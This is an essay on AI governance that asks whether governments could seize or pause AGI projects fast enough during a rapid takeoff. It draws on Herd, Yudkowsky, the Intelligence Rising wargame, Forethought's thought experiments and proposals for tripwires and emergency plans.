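Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), thinks governments will probably take control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it becomes superintelligent. He calls this "highly probable" in *Governments will take control of AGI before it’s ASI, right?* He expects politicians to miss what AGI means until it is too late, but does not expect everyone in national security to miss it. Without nationalising the company, a government could send a few armed officials to insist on a say in every important decision. Moving the project abroad would only put it under another government's control.

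His longer essay, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, describes a gentler start. Officials visit the leading companies, ask to follow their progress unofficially, and mention the legal consequences a company could face for refusing. They take formal control when AGI seems close. Herd thinks takeoff would have to be quite fast for a company to escape a determined government with jurisdiction over its staff. On this view, a few years of visible progress would give such a government enough time to take control, though he is much less sure that governments would act soon enough to stop AGI from spreading to other projects.

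Herd says that he is not an expert on government or law, and his belief that existing laws are enough rests partly on answers from chatbots. The quick order against Fable 5 supports part of this belief. But judges struck down much of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, and no official has yet shown a clear legal power to stop training. Herd also assumes that the whole government wants control, but in 2026 the president said he would not nationalise the companies, and his advisers disagreed about much weaker measures.

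Yudkowsky doubts that alarm would lead to the right action. Christiano had predicted that by the time extremely powerful AI arrived, the world would already be changing wildly and everyone would probably be "freaking out". Yudkowsky replied in 2021 by pointing to Covid. Governments were alarmed, in a sense, but once rich countries had most of the vaccines they needed, they did not rush to build more factories, and the American drug regulator continued to work slowly. Politicians did not even discuss many things that an alarmed expert would have done immediately. Yudkowsky thinks people who have warned about a danger for years enjoy imagining that a crisis will finally make others adopt their favourite policies.

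Aschenbrenner used the same pandemic to argue that governments can act extremely fast. The two accounts are compatible, because governments took only some measures quickly. Within weeks they closed businesses and spent huge sums, which they already knew how to do, but they were slower when a measure required new factories or different rules. American officials also used familiar measures in 2026, when they warned bankers, sent an export-control letter and negotiated voluntary commitments. A frightened government will probably act quickly, but with the tools it already has.

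### What players did in 43 simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what usually happened in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition to build very powerful AI, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents about two years, in which a team chooses what AI research to pursue and can take only two policy actions. Teams may keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

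Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. The groups came from universities, student societies, think tanks, training courses, insurers and AI companies, and the published breakdown has no category for serving officials. At least 39 sessions included an AI expert. The people playing presidents were therefore often better informed about AI than real presidents are.

Government players still tended to act late. Some were working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating large numbers of jobs or pursuing the most advanced AI in the game. The American team usually waited until near the end to try to nationalise companies or partner with them. Nationalisation was harder for the American team than for the Chinese team because the facilitator made the Americans overcome opposition in Congress or the courts. American partnerships often let the company make the final decision on whether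 to deploy its AI.

Leaders also tried to negotiate in the last turns, but they usually ran out of time before finding terms that both countries could accept. In the few games where they agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, at least one party usually cheated. In quite a few others, the side that was behind attacked the side that was ahead to stop it from finishing. The facilitator explicitly offered a chance to delay to almost every team about to deploy the most advanced AI, but an imminent safety concern never led a team to delay.

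Teams had the best chances when they recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on ways to check compliance. However, some governments passed strong safety policies in the first turns and then moved on to other goals.

This is weaker evidence than 43 sessions may suggest. Three facilitators, who had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper, drew the lessons from memory. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the sessions. They had also designed the game so that companies would race ahead of any government that did not act in advance, which makes the governments' slowness partly a result of the rules.

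The refusal to delay is harder to explain in this way, because players were free to choose. But a session lasted less than five hours on average, and someone who wants to see how a game ends has little reason to wait. Real leaders would have far more to lose. The sessions are most useful as a list of things that can go wrong when negotiations start late. A government could test these again with the officials who would make the decisions.

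### A century of change in a decade

Forethought uses a thought experiment to show why institutions might fall behind even when everyone in them is competent. It compresses every discovery, invention and political change from 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926 and led to the bombing of Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

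If technology advanced ten times as fast and people also thought, talked and voted ten times as fast, the same history would happen sooner. But AI would speed up some things much more than others, so Forethought suggests a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical speed but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They would have to make the same decisions with a tenth of the time to understand them.

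The response times above look worse in such a decade. While a government spent eight months recruiting experts, the world would go through almost seven years' worth of technological change. By the time the team was ready, the problem officials had assigned it might be the wrong one to study.

Forethought argues that AI could cause a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It estimates that AI research effort would be growing at least 25-fold a year around the time it matched the effort of all human researchers, which grows by less than 5% a year. To get the 25-fold figure, Forethought assumes that the compute available to run AI keeps growing at its recent pace and that models use it ten times as efficiently each year as the year before.

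Progress would still be uneven. AI could advance mathematics and computer science much faster than drug development, which has to wait for clinical trials. A minister might see almost no change in hospitals while AI software advanced by several generations.

### How preparation shortens the response

A government that starts with neither experts nor suitable laws might need a year to get both, even if it works on them at the same time. That would be too late if only 10.5 months remained. A government that already has both can consult its experts as quickly as Burnham did and send an order as quickly as the Commerce Department did, so it would have a reasonable chance even with three weeks left.

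Officials can also agree in advance on what evidence should make them act. Sarma and colleagues recommend using different evidence for different policies. Security measures should depend on what a model can do in tests before its release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a danger as soon as it exists. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, if the government has already built and funded the programmes. Support for research should continue whatever officials believe about timing.

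They suggest signs for reassessing plans, such as an AI that can complete several-week software projects by itself. Yearly reviews would be too slow if AI transformed the world in the late 2020s, so they want officials to follow several indicators continuously, more like financial traders.

However, Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic tripwires. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that experts expected to last for years, but none of these events changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to set in advance, people dispute what crossing it means, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

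This caution is sensible for drastic measures, but in a fast takeoff, a two-month argument about what a test result means would use up nearly half of a 4.5-month window. A government could reduce the delay by having a trigger automatically set off only modest, reversible steps. For instance, if a company reported that AI was doing more than half of its research, it might automatically receive resident inspectors, and the head of government would have to hold a meeting within 48 hours. Officials would still decide whether to order a shutdown, but they would start considering it weeks earlier.

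Emergency plans also save time, because officials can work out the details in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a national AGI project prepare plans as detailed as the one the United States kept for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. One plan would cover a long pause in the project's own training after a credible warning of catastrophe. Another would cover a nuclear-armed country threatening to attack because it believed the project was close to a decisive strategic advantage. A third would cover convincing evidence that China had built AGI or was about to.

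A government with no project of its own could prepare much the same plans. It would need to know which official signs an order, which law the order relies on, which data centres it applies to and who checks that the chips have stopped. It could work this out without an accurate forecast of when AGI will arrive, but it would need to practise the plans, because an untested plan may name an official who has left or rely on a power that a court has since removed.

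AI could shorten the time officials need to understand a new situation. Forethought wants governments to remove rules that make advanced AI needlessly hard to use, and wants developers to build and test tools for advice and negotiation before takeoff begins. If these tools improve as AI does, they could make up for some of the time people lose, but not all of it, because people still have to read the advice and institutions still have fixed schedules.

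Preparation can also do harm. Sarma and colleagues note that badly designed rules can favour large companies over new ones and discourage useful research, and that nobody can count the inventions people never pursued. Skilled evaluators, secure access to models and a tested chain of command seem worth paying for at any takeoff speed. A standing power to shut down companies is harder to justify if takeoff takes 27 years, because every government in that time could misuse it.

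### The danger of acting quickly without understanding

Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis discussions, later wrote that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a very different and much riskier course. Forethought quotes him to show how haste affects decisions. His point would also apply to an outsider who has just learned about a dangerous AI project, and who would understand the technology less well than Kennedy's colleagues understood missiles.

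Some writers on AI policy think a half-informed government could do more harm than an ignorant one. A government that doesn't take AGI seriously may still slow AI down because voters worry about jobs or children's safety. If it sees AGI as a source of enormous power but pays little attention to the risk of losing control, it has a strong reason to race its rivals. It has a good reason to stop only if it also understands that risk.

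Fear could also push other countries into rash decisions. Leicht, in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, warns that governments may strike first if they believe a rival is about to gain a permanent advantage. His examples are Germany in 1914, which feared Russia's growing military strength, and Israel in 1967, which reacted to an Egyptian build-up. A president who publicly seized the leading AI company to make it safe might therefore convince other governments that an attack was urgent. Leicht also expects accidents to cause lasting political reactions, as Three Mile Island did against American nuclear power. Such a reaction might slow a dangerous project, but it could equally block harmless uses of AI.

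The most serious objection is that fast government action could concentrate power. Emergency orders let very few people make the decisions, and control of AGI could keep those people in power permanently. Herd worries that government control could put AGI in the wrong hands and turn competition between companies into a more hostile race between states.

He replies that leaving AGI with companies has similar dangers. Somebody will control the first AGI in either case, and he isn't sure whether he would prefer Sam Altman or the US government. If governments limit the number of projects, fewer projects could lose control of their AI or use it for an attack. He also thinks governments are usually more patient than companies, and that the United States and China might cooperate to keep AGI from spreading, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. He doesn't claim that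 this settles the matter or say whether people should encourage governments to take control.

The argument about numbers is reasonable, but it supports limits on AI projects more than it supports handing one to a president. A government can order a company to pause without gaining the use of its models, so a pause concentrates much less power than a takeover. It is also quicker and easier to reverse. A legislature could make emergency pauses expire after, say, 60 days unless it or a court renewed them, and could require a separate vote before the government used the company's models for its own purposes. Forethought argues that countries have to create safeguards against extreme concentrations of power before an intelligence explosion, because whoever holds such power afterwards would have little reason to accept them.
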